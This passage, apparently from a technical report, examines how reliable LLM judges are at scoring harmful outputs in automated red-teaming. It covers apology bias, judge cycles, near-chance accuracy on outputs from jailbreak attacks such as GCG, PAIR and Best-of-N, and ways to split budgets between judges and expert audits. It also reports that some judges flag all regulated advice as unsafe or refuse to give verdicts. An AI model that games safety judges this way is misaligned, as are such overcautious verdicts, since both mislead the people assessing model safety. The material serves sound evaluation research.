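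Some of the disagreement arises because the annotators had special training and a detailed rubric, while the models had much less guidance. Experts also disagree with each other. For *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored fifty responses for harm. Their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.68, and one specialist was consistently stricter than the others. A judge can't match the experts' consensus more closely than the experts match each other. *FUSE* therefore claims only that its automated judge preserves the ordering its analysis needs. The judge's scores were closest to the experts' on the most harmful responses, which is encouraging for a search, although close scores don't guarantee the right order among the top few.

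### An apology at the start

Language models usually apologize when they refuse harmful requests, so an apology is a good sign that a reply is safe, but a model can also apologize and then comply. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how judges handle this case by adding a sentence to the start of existing replies. In one example, the reply opens with an apology and a statement that, as a chatbot, the model can't respond, followed by the ten requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The judge compared each altered reply with the original, and the right answer was a tie because the rest of the text was the same.

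The next table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge called the apologetic version safer, minus the share in which it called the original safer. A perfect judge would score 0.

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic version |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% |
| Command R Plus | −2% |
| Command R | −49% |

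The effect was much smaller when the two replies came from different models and so had real differences. In that case, adding apologies to all of one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Rewording a reply at greater length changed the win rate by less than 2.5 points. Length may matter more in other tasks, since GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred elaborate answers in the experiments on answer quality.

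In a red team's pool, a preference for apologies would lower the rank of any output that starts by refusing and then gives the full recipe. The effect would be strongest between near-identical outputs, which automated red-teaming produces in large numbers. A judge's agreement with people didn't reliably predict whether an apology would change its verdict, so a team has to test for this preference separately. The team can do this without human labels by adding an apology to some of its own outputs and counting how often the verdict changes.

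*HarmProfile* (2026) still uses an older judge, GPT-4o-mini, to choose the more harmful of two responses. The judge is told to pick the response that gives more actionable dangerous information, and it can declare a tie. A question that specific may well reduce the influence of apologies, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions.

### Cycles and close pairs

Judges can also contradict themselves by producing cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on ordinary instructions, not harmful ones. They took answers from three models at a time and had a judge compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in about 4% of cases when the three models clearly differed in quality, and in 8.5% when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent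 in 21% to 23% of cases, whichever models it compared.

For comparison, if coin flips decided the three comparisons among three items, they would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results could therefore be mostly noise, combined with a preference for one position. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences in the study, when averaged over all the instructions, contained no cycles among 20 models. A red team can't average over instructions because it is comparing single outputs.

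Brocai and Becker reply that this kind of inconsistency is to be expected when two texts are close. In their tests on 200 school texts and 200 student essays, they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts. Full cycles then made up 0.0% of triples for all six judges, which included GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the inconsistencies had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", which is logically possible because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

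Their best evidence is that an inconsistent judge can still rank well. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order was swapped, while GPT-5.4-nano kept it on 78%. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, a judge's consistency on the quarter of pairs whose items were furthest apart correlated strongly with how well it ranked (0.90). The correlation for consistency over all pairs was weaker (0.56) and not statistically significant.

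A judge's rank correlation with the truth is almost no guide to whether it can pick the single worst output, because mistakes between closely ranked outputs barely lower the correlation but can change which one is ranked worst. Suppose a judge ranks 1,000 outputs perfectly, except that it puts the ten worst in random order. Its rank correlation with the truth is about 0.999999, but it picks the right output as the worst only one time in ten.

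If those ten outputs really are almost equally harmful, a wrong choice among them does little damage. A mistake is more serious when the judge treats two outputs as close but one is much more harmful. Brocai and Becker found that every judge was somewhat inconsistent even on the pairs that people had ranked furthest apart, and they attribute this to a real mismatch between the judge's standard and people's. For harm, such a pair might be a working recipe and one that leaves out a vital step. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve. Their data come from education, so they don't show how often judges get such pairs wrong when comparing harm.

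### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Newer judges do well on ordinary safety data. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, matched the human safe/unsafe labels on 91.9% of 16,422 items in one public dataset and 93.0% of 11,708 in another. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed 86.0% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

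High agreement can mislead when most outputs belong to one class. In a pool where 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with the truth 99% of the time and is useless for a search. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues found this problem in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), when they translated responses into five languages to see whether six judges would keep their verdicts. On questions about topics such as financial advice, Cohere's Command A gave the same safety verdict in 98.7% of cases. But it gave almost everything the same label, so its agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

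The same judges were more reliable on violence and crime, where chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. Some of their disagreements about advice came from different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give any advice in regulated fields. If the red team agrees, these ratings aren't errors, so the team should define harm before it measures an error rate.

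Tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, find more mistakes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teamers labelled 600 attempts, 400 of them against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The automated evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed 33% of the successful attempts in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A search that drops everything the evaluator doesn't flag would lose about one in three successful biology attacks, and one of those may be the output the team most needs to see. The red-teamers weren't experts in these subjects, so their labels may also contain errors.

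*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 responses with human labels. Ten of these were harmful responses that the paper's own judge had confidently passed as safe. Both models caught the same one and missed the other nine. But on borderline cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses. It also flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1% of them.

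These are small numbers from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't give an overall error rate. The two annotators also disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses, and some of the "misses" may be mistakes in the human labels. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a much stronger judge will catch what a weaker one confidently missed.

A judge may also give no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no verdict for eight of the 200 responses. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human-rights violations, one judge's safety filter disproportionately blocked cases that involved violations. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a judge model without safety training partly to avoid such refusals. A team should send outputs without a verdict to an expert or another judge rather than discard them, because they may include the worst ones.

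Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench*, the Grok, Gemini and Fanar judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, and with one prompt Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about twenty to one. Another judge had more false alarms than misses. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for a search. If the judge is used only to draw up a shortlist for experts to read, the one with more false alarms is usually better, because the experts can remove harmless outputs from the list but will never see the harmful ones the judge missed.

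### Near chance on attacked models

The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tests judges on the kind of outputs that automated attacks produce. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used them to attack four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples many replies.
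- GCG adds a string of characters to the request and changes it step by step until the model is likely to start its reply by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also uses a judge's verdicts as feedback.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with random changes to the spelling and keeps the output a judge considers most harmful.

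A version of the StrongREJECT judge then scored every output, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired annotators for another 4,272. The annotators had to pass a quiz first, and the researchers checked 90 of their labels and agreed with 95%. The labels run from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and anything from 3 up counts as harmful. They measure whether the model tried to comply, so a recipe that wouldn't work can still count as harmful.

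Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier, all specialized safety models from 2024, also judged the same outputs. For the main test, the researchers balanced the outputs so that half were harmful by the human labels, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the four judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

Accuracy depended on both the attack and the model attacked. With direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. Accuracy also varied by type of harm, and it differed widely between requests.

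Changing the threshold for "harmful" wouldn't have helped. The paper shows this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful output gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GCG down to 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE. If a team compared outputs by JailJudge's scores, the error rate p on pairs of one harmful and one harmless output would range from 0.36 for GCG to 0.52 for GCG-REINFORCE, which is slightly worse than chance.

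#### Two reasons why other studies find higher accuracy

The labelled outputs had all fooled or convinced one judge already, so they included few of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Suppose 90% of a pool consists of easy refusals, on which a judge is right 99% of the time, and the judge is right half the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. The near-chance results on attacked models are therefore compatible with the 92% to 93% that GPT-5-Nano reached on ordinary data. The near-chance results are more relevant to a search, because the refusals drop out early and the judge then has to choose among the remaining outputs.

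The judges are also old and small by 2026 standards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* predicts that its findings will carry over to newer models, but it tested none as judges. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on borderline cases suggest that a frontier model would be more accurate. The four results that matter most for a search don't depend on the judges' exact accuracy: errors depend on the attack, judges share errors, attacks can exploit a judge, and false alarms accumulate.

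Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the study can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. The paper also gives contradictory figures for how many of the labelled outputs were harmful, so readers can't use those figures to work out how often StrongREJECT's flags were right.

#### Correcting for precision

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. Suppose one attack gets a flagged output for 90 of 100 requests, and the judge's precision on its outputs is 30%. Another gets a flagged output for 50 of 100, and the precision is 70%. The corrected success rates are 27% and 35%, so the attack with fewer flags succeeds more often.

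In the study, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared on Gemma-3-1B, but the lowest after the correction. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that a judge can change how attacks rank whenever its true or false positive rate differs between them. A team therefore needs to measure the judge's precision on each attack separately, which requires human labels for each.

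The correction removes false alarms but can't add successes that the judge missed. It also treats each request as if it had one flagged output. With several, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is higher. At a precision of 30%, that chance is 30% for one flagged output, 83% for five and 97% for ten, if the false alarms are independent. The paper therefore advises collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. That advice is good, but the assumption of independence is doubtful, because some requests were much harder to judge than others. If the judge always flags a certain kind of harmless reply to a request, all ten flags may be wrong.

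The researchers also built two datasets from their labels. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests where the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. This selection suits a benchmark for comparing attacks, but a red team can't skip the harms that are hard to judge. JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right, and a team could use it to test a new judge before relying on it.

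### Panels share their mistakes

Adding judges helps less than one might hope on the outputs in JudgeStressTest, because the judges tend to be wrong on the same outputs. For three of the four judges, the paper reports how often the judge was right when all the others were wrong: 17%, 23% and 30% of the time. If errors were independent, these figures would be close to the judges' overall accuracies of 51% to 59%. Averaging the four judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong, so agreement among judges is not good evidence that they are right.

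Alali and colleagues found the same pattern for counterspeech. When OLMo 2 32B compared two replies to the same post, its average kappa was 0.39 with the other 11 models and 0.11 with the experts. It agreed more with another model than with the experts in 109 of 132 cases.

Model judges don't always agree with each other more than they agree with people, though. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, GPT-4o agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 92.1% of items and with the human on 86.0%, but the difference nearly disappears after correcting for chance, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.74. GPT-4o's kappa with Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower, at 0.70. These were clearer cases than the outputs in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and judges probably share more mistakes on harder cases.

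A panel works best when its members have opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, whose judgments apologies barely affected, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which agreed relatively well with people and had opposite position biases. This panel was more robust than panels of all the large or all the small models, but it still favoured apologies and was still sensitive to position. Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be, and choosing members with opposite biases raises that limit only for biases the team already knows about.

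### How a search collects mistakes

A search keeps the outputs that the judge rates as most harmful. These include outputs that are very harmful and outputs whose harm the judge has overestimated, so the judge's mistakes are more common among the outputs kept than in the full pool.

As with the poison recipes earlier, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a pool of 10,000 outputs contains 10 harmful ones, and the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01. It flags about 9 of the harmful outputs (10 × 0.9) and about 100 of the harmless ones (9,990 × 0.01). The judge is right about 99% of the pool, but only 8% of the outputs it flags are harmful.

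The same judge's flags would be correct 99% of the time in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and 91% of the time in a pool of 10,000 outputs with 1,000 harmful ones. The team therefore has to measure precision on the pool it is searching, or calculate it using the share of harmful outputs in that pool, rather than take it from a published benchmark.

Trying an attack many times has a similar effect. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, if a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

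1 − (1 − f)^K.

With f = 0.01, the chance of at least one false success is 1% for one attempt, 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. An attack like Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts, and then even f = 0.001 makes a false success almost certain. This can happen even if the attack isn't designed to fool the judge, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

GCG-REINFORCE adjusts its prompts so that a judge will find the outputs more harmful, which means it can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the outputs. This may be partly because the study only included outputs StrongREJECT had already flagged, so even the early ones were fairly harmful. Still, a late output from a long attack isn't necessarily more harmful than an early one.

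#### The top score in a pool of 1,000

Scores have the same problem as flags. Suppose the severities of 1,000 outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score for each output is its severity plus a random error with the same distribution. The most severe of the 1,000 outputs has an expected severity of 3.2.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so they spread √2 times as widely as the severities, and the highest score is about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. Severity and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that score is error, and the output that received it has an expected severity of only 2.3. By a rough numerical calculation, that output is truly the worst one about one time in eight.

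A severity of 2.3 is still far above average, so the search has found a harmful output. But about ten other outputs will be more severe.

The next table gives the expected severity of the output with the highest average score when the judge scores every output several times.

| Scores per output | Errors all independent | Half the error variance persistent | Errors all persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
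| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Collecting more outputs helps in every column, though less than it would with a perfect judge. With 10,000 outputs and one score each, the winner's expected severity rises from 2.3 to 2.7, while the true worst output's expected severity rises from 3.2 to 3.9.

Pairwise comparison doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose all the judge's errors are persistent and it always picks the output that seems more harmful to it. Its answers then contain no cycles, but every correct search procedure still returns the output that would have had the highest score, which has an expected severity of 2.3.

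## Dividing a budget between cheap judgements and audits

If a judge's errors are persistent, only audits can correct them, so a team has to decide how much of its budget to spend on audits. Suppose a judge call costs 1 unit and an audit costs 20. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio, with a model call at one cent and a human review at 20 cents. The ratio is low for red-teaming, where a chemist who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes checking a recipe costs $10, as much as 1,000 judge calls at a cent each.

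Auditing all 1,000 outputs in the pool takes 20,000 units and is certain to find the worst output, W, because the team treats audits as the truth. The team could use fewer units, 5,400 in total, by putting 5,000 into comparisons and 400 into auditing a shortlist of 20. To draw up the shortlist, it can split the pool at random into 20 groups of 50, run a bracket in each group, and take the 20 winners. The brackets have 980 matches in total, so 5,000 comparisons are enough for five votes per match.

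The plan succeeds only if W reaches the shortlist, which requires winning about six matches. The next table gives W's chance of doing so when the judge's errors are independent. In the last column, matches stop early once one output has a large enough lead, and later rounds require a larger lead.

| Judge's error rate p | Five votes per match | Stopping early, about 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
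| 0.1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 65% |

Using all 5,400 units to audit random outputs would find W 27% of the time. Even a judge with p = 0.3 is therefore useful, but finding W 95% of the time with that judge takes about 13,000 units.

With p = 0.3 and early stopping, the exact split between comparisons and audits hardly changes W's chance of reaching the shortlist. If the team instead formed 62 groups of 16, audited the 62 winners, and made fewer comparisons to stay within budget, that chance would still be about 65%. Even so, the longer shortlist is the better choice because W has to win only four matches instead of six, so the team depends less on the judge. For the judge described earlier that reliably misjudges a fifth of all pairs, the longer shortlist raises the upper limit on W's chance from 26% (0.8⁶) to 41% (0.8⁴).

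The team could also pay for a stronger judge. A judge with p = 0.1 provides about five times as much evidence per call as one with p = 0.3, according to the formula for the evidence in one vote, so it is worth up to about five times the price. If it costs more than that, the team can use it only in the later rounds, which have few matches.

Spending on audits is often better than spending on more outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with one noisy score each, collecting and scoring 9,000 more raised the top scorer's expected severity only from 2.3 to 2.7. By a rough calculation, auditing the 20 top scorers from the original 1,000 and keeping the most severe gives an expected severity of about 3.1, for 400 units. The audits help this much even if all the judge's errors are persistent, provided its errors on different outputs are unrelated.

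### A blind spot for one kind of harm

Errors on similar outputs are often related. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, missed a much larger share of successful attacks in biology than in cybersecurity.

Suppose the pool contains 50 dangerous laboratory protocols, including W, and the judge can't reliably assess laboratory work. When it compares a protocol with a milder output of another kind, it picks the protocol only 30% of the time. Taking the majority of five votes lowers this to 16%, and more votes would lower it further. At 16%, W's chance of winning six such matches is about 2 in 100,000, while twenty outputs picked at random would include W 2% of the time.

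Auditing the shortlist does not reveal this. The experts may find that all 20 outputs are harmful, so the team may conclude that the judge works well.

The team can detect the judge's blind spot by auditing some randomly chosen outputs outside the shortlist. Sixty audits use 1,200 units and have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 50 protocols. If an expert finds a very harmful protocol that the judge rated as mild, the team can search the pool for the other protocols and audit them all, using at most another 980 units. The total is about 7,600 units, still well below 20,000.

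Random audits are good at finding a kind of output that the judge misjudges, but not at finding a single misjudged output. If W were the only output the judge underrated, 60 random audits would find it 6% of the time.

If the team can sort its outputs by topic, it should spread the random audits over the topics. Ao and colleagues recommend a minimum audit rate within each segment of the data, because the overall rate can be reasonable even when one segment gets no audits. With 12 topics, each would get five of the 60 audits.

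### A shortlist guaranteed to contain the worst output

The shortlist of 20 is not guaranteed to contain W. *The Importance of Being Expert* (Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, 2015) gives a method that always keeps W, but it requires stronger assumptions about the judge. In this method, cheap workers shorten the list and experts choose from what remains.

In an initial experiment on a crowdsourcing site, workers compared pictures to see which had fewer dots, and cars to see which was more expensive, with at least 21 answers per pair. For dots, the majority became almost always right as the number of workers grew. For cars whose prices differed by up to 20%, the majority was right only 60% to 70% of the time, however many workers answered, because most people don't know what a particular car costs.

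The method therefore uses a threshold model like that of Ajtai and colleagues, in which answers are reliable only when two severities differ by more than a threshold. Experts have a much smaller threshold than cheap workers. Let u be the number of outputs that cheap workers can't reliably tell apart from W, counting W itself. For a pool of n outputs, the method works as follows:

1. Split the pool into groups of 4u outputs. Have cheap workers compare every pair within each group.
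2. Discard every output that loses u or more comparisons.
3. Form new groups from the remaining outputs and repeat until fewer than 2u are left.
4. Let experts choose among these.

W is never removed, because removal takes u losses and W can lose only to the u − 1 other outputs close to it. At most 2u − 1 outputs in a group can lose fewer than u times, so each round removes about half the pool. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues prove that the cheap stage takes at most 4nu comparisons and leaves at most 2u − 1 outputs, including W.

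If the experts also compare pairs, the output they return is within twice their own threshold of W. The theorem allows 2u^1.5 expert comparisons for this, or 63 when u = 10. That seems too low, because up to 19 outputs can remain, and the bound of Ajtai and colleagues gives about 166 comparisons for that many. A red team can instead audit all 19, which uses 380 units of the budget and identifies W exactly.

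The guarantee is expensive at the prices used here. With 1,000 outputs and u = 10, the cheap stage can take up to 40,000 comparisons, which cost twice as much as auditing the whole pool. The worst-case cost is below that of a full audit only when one audit costs more than about 4u comparisons, so at 20 units per audit, u has to be below five. If a chemist charged 1,000 units per audit, the same procedure would cost at most 59,000 units, compared with a million for auditing everything. In the paper's simulations, which measure average costs, using both cheap judges and experts cost less than using only experts once an expert comparison cost at least ten times as much as a cheap one.

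A better algorithm couldn't avoid most of these comparisons. An output that has lost all of its first u − 1 comparisons could still be W, because its opponents could all be outputs that cheap workers confuse with W. A method that guarantees to keep W can therefore discard an output only after about u comparisons. Reducing 1,000 outputs to 20 means discarding 980, which takes at least about 490 × u comparisons because each comparison involves two outputs. The 5,000 comparisons in the earlier plan can't guarantee that W reaches the shortlist if u is much above ten.

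The team also needs to estimate u. An overestimate only raises the cost, but an underestimate can eliminate W. In simulations, W reached the expert stage 99% of the time when the estimate was 80% of the true u, 82% when it was half, and 38% when it was a fifth. To estimate u, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues count how often workers err when comparing the known maximum of a training set with the other items. A red team could do this with an earlier pool that experts have fully audited, if the new pool is similar.

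The proof assumes that cheap workers never err on pairs beyond the threshold, although, according to the paper, the results extend to occasional errors. A blind spot is more serious. If the judge can rank a dangerous protocol below a vague hint, its threshold is so large that u may include most of the pool, and the cheap judgements then remove very little.

### Correcting the judge with selective audits

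A team that can run only a few audits might reasonably use them on outputs the judge is unsure about. This is a good way to find individual mistakes, but it biases any average the team calculates from the audits.

Ao and colleagues study this problem for companies that choose between service configurations, such as chatbots with different models and prompts. They treat it as best-arm identification, the task of finding the slot machine with the highest average payout. In each round, the procedure picks a configuration, runs it on a random case and gets a judge's score F between 0 and 1. It then decides whether to pay for an audit, which gives the true score Y. The procedure should find the configuration with the highest average true score, and fail with probability at most δ.

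The judge's scores alone can't achieve this. Suppose the judge gives each of two chatbots a score of 1 on half its cases and 0 on the other half. Their true averages could be 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.6, and the judge's scores would be the same. Any procedure without audits picks the wrong chatbot at least half the time in at least one of these two situations.

#### Why the audits need weights

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions. The judge is confident about 800 answers, of which 90% are good, and unsure about 200, of which 50% are good. Overall, 82% of the answers are good. A company that audits only the unsure answers would estimate 50%. If it audits half of the unsure answers and 5% of the confident ones, it finds 50 good answers in the first 100 audits and 36 in the other 40. The plain average is 61%, which is far too low, and more audits at the same rates wouldn't change that.

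The company can correct the estimate by dividing each audit result by the probability of auditing that case. An audited unsure case then counts as two cases and an audited confident case as 20. The estimate becomes (50 × 2 + 36 × 20)/1,000, which is the correct 82%. If the company never audits confident cases, no weighting can correct the estimate, because the audits provide no information about those cases.

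Ao and colleagues apply the weights only to the judge's errors. They estimate a configuration's average true score by the average of

F + (A/π)·(Y − F),

where π is the probability of an audit, and A is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if not. On average, the second term removes the judge's bias. When the judge is nearly right, Y − F is small, so the correction adds little noise.

Their procedure, PP-LUCB, calculates a range for each configuration's true average that remains valid however long the procedure runs. It repeatedly tests the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit, and stops when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit. An optional rule makes the chance of an audit proportional to the typical size of the judge's error. If the squared error is five times as large for one kind of case, the rule audits that kind about 2.2 times as often (√5).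 Every case must have a minimum chance of an audit, but a very low minimum makes the estimate unstable. At 1%, a single audit could count as 100 cases.

#### Savings in the experiments

In an earlier version of the paper, which uses the prices of 1 and 20, Ao and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated configurations. The average cost was 809 units, compared with 1,552 when all cases were audited at the same rate. In a test on customer-support tickets, the procedure chose the best of three configurations in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by about 90%. That reduction reflects the settings, since the procedure audited about one ticket in ten and was compared with auditing every ticket. The procedure did worse when the best candidates were closer, choosing the best of six language models in only 32% of trials.

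These results also don't demonstrate the guarantee. Each support-ticket trial had at most 200 evaluations. With that few, the formula in that version gives each average a margin of error of more than 3 in either direction, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1. The stopping rule can't have confirmed the winners unless the experiments used narrower margins than the paper proves. Presumably the procedure often returned the leader when its budget ran out. In the revised version, Ao and colleagues report that in a test with four configurations, none of 1,000 runs of PP-LUCB stopped within 2,000 rounds.

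Another experiment in the revised version is more convincing. Four configurations classified 385 questions from bank customers, and one human label per question could check all four answers. The configurations agreed on 338 questions, so labelling those couldn't change which configuration scored best. Finding a configuration within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 labels when questions were chosen at random, and 28 when they were chosen only from the 47 on which the configurations disagreed. This reduced the total cost, including the cost of generating the answers, by 82%.

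A red team can't skip outputs just because its judges agree on them. The bank could skip questions on which its four configurations agreed because it only wanted to compare them, and a shared mistake affects all four equally. If several judges agree that W is harmless and the red team skips it, the team misses the worst output in the pool.

#### What would have to change for single outputs

PP-LUCB finds the configuration with the best average, and auditing one of a chatbot's answers provides information about its other answers. A single output has no average to estimate, so auditing it reveals only its own severity. If the team treated each of its 1,000 outputs as a configuration, PP-LUCB would have to audit nearly all of them.

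The method could compare prompts instead of outputs. The team would draw fresh replies to each prompt and look for the prompt with the highest average severity. This would help the team decide which weakness to fix, but a prompt with a low average can still produce the worst single reply.

A team could also use weighted audits to estimate the judge's average error for each kind of output. If the judge scores laboratory protocols three points too low on average, adding three points to all of them would bring many onto the shortlist. This assumes that the error is similar for all protocols, which the anchor labels discussed earlier could help check. The audits should give each output a score because, as Ao and colleagues point out, an expert's preference between two outputs can't be used to score any others.

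The bank experiment suggests one way for red teams to reduce auditing work. If ten outputs answer the same request for a poison, a chemist can list the steps a working recipe needs and check all ten outputs against that list, which should take much less work than ten separate audits.

### How many audits a judge can save

A judge can replace only some of the audits a team needs to estimate how often a model causes harm. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study methods that use a few trusted labels to correct a large number of judge labels. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were smaller.

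The limit applies to estimating a model's accuracy when each answer is simply right or wrong and the trusted labels cover a random sample. Even with unlimited free judge labels, a team still needs 1 − ρ² times as many trusted labels as it would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the model and the judge are both right 90% of the time. The correlation is highest if the judge catches every wrong answer and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 20% of the answers, half of them correctly, so ρ² = 0.44. A team that needed 100 trusted labels without the judge would need 56 with it. As both accuracies rise together towards 100%, the largest possible saving in trusted labels approaches one half.

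It is hard for a judge to be right as often as a model that rarely causes harm. If 1% of the model's outputs are harmful, the model counts as right 99% of the time. The earlier judge, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, is right 98.9% of the time, so the limit applies to it. Its ρ² is 0.42, so it saves 42% of the audits.

Choosing audits by the judge's verdict, with the right weights, can save much more. The judge flags about 1.9% of outputs. If the team uses 23% of its audits on flagged outputs and chooses the rest at random from the other outputs, it needs about a sixth as many audits as it would without the judge. The limit doesn't apply here because the audits are no longer a simple random sample.

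The limit also doesn't apply to a search for the worst output, so it doesn't rule out auditing a shortlist of 20 outputs instead of all 1,000. But skipping the other 980 means trusting the judge that none of them is the worst.

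## What can be certified with an imperfect judge

A team that audits 20 outputs out of 1,000 knows which of the 20 is the most severe. The people who approve a release will probably want to hear more than that, and it's easy to promise them too much. A certificate is a statement about the model that is false with at most a stated probability, often 5%, under stated assumptions. A team might want a certificate for any of these claims:

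1. This output is the worst in the pool.
2. The model can produce harm at least this severe.
3. The model's failure rate (the share of its outputs that are harmful) is below a limit α when the prompts come from a stated source.
4. The model never does worse than this.

### What each claim needs

Comparisons can support the first claim if the judge's errors are independent and the gaps aren't too small. If the errors are persistent, the team has to audit every output that might be the worst. A weaker version of the claim requires fewer audits. Suppose experts audit a random 255 of the 980 outputs outside the shortlist and find none worse than the shortlist's worst. The team can then be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 980 are worse.

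The second claim needs just one audited output. It doesn't matter how the team found the output or how often the judge was wrong, because an expert has read it. The output has to come from the model under test, so a reply from the unsafe version that Angell and colleagues use for importance sampling wouldn't count. The claim doesn't show how often the model produces such harm.

For the third claim, the team needs a random sample of outputs from the stated source and a way to account for the judge's mistakes.

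No finite search can establish the fourth claim. A model that fails once in 100,000 outputs has a 90% chance of producing 10,000 random outputs without a failure. A larger sample lowers the failure rate that could go unnoticed, but never to zero. Extreme-value forecasts can extrapolate beyond the sample only by assuming that the trend among the riskiest queries continues.

### Testing a failure rate with a judge

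*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for the third claim. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at least α, and certifies the model only if the data make this implausible. The team chooses the accepted risk of certifying an unsafe model, here 5%. The test needs a small set of outputs labelled by humans and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. Both must be random samples.

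Suppose α is 5%. Experts label 1,000 outputs and find 40 harmful ones. The judge flags 38 of these 40, and also 12 of the 960 harmless outputs. The test then has four steps:

1. Estimate the judge's true and false positive rates. The TPR is 38/40 = 0.95, and the FPR is 12/960 = 0.0125.
2. Convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags. If exactly 5% of outputs were harmful, the judge would flag a share α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α = 0.0125 + 0.9375 × 0.05, or 5.9%.
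3. Lower this limit to allow for chance, by 1.645 standard errors. Here that gives 5.3%.
4. Have the judge label the large set, say 100,000 outputs, and certify the model if it flags less than 5.3% of them.

The square of the standard error is

α′(1−α′)/n + α²·TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ + (1−α)²·FPR(1−FPR)/n₀,

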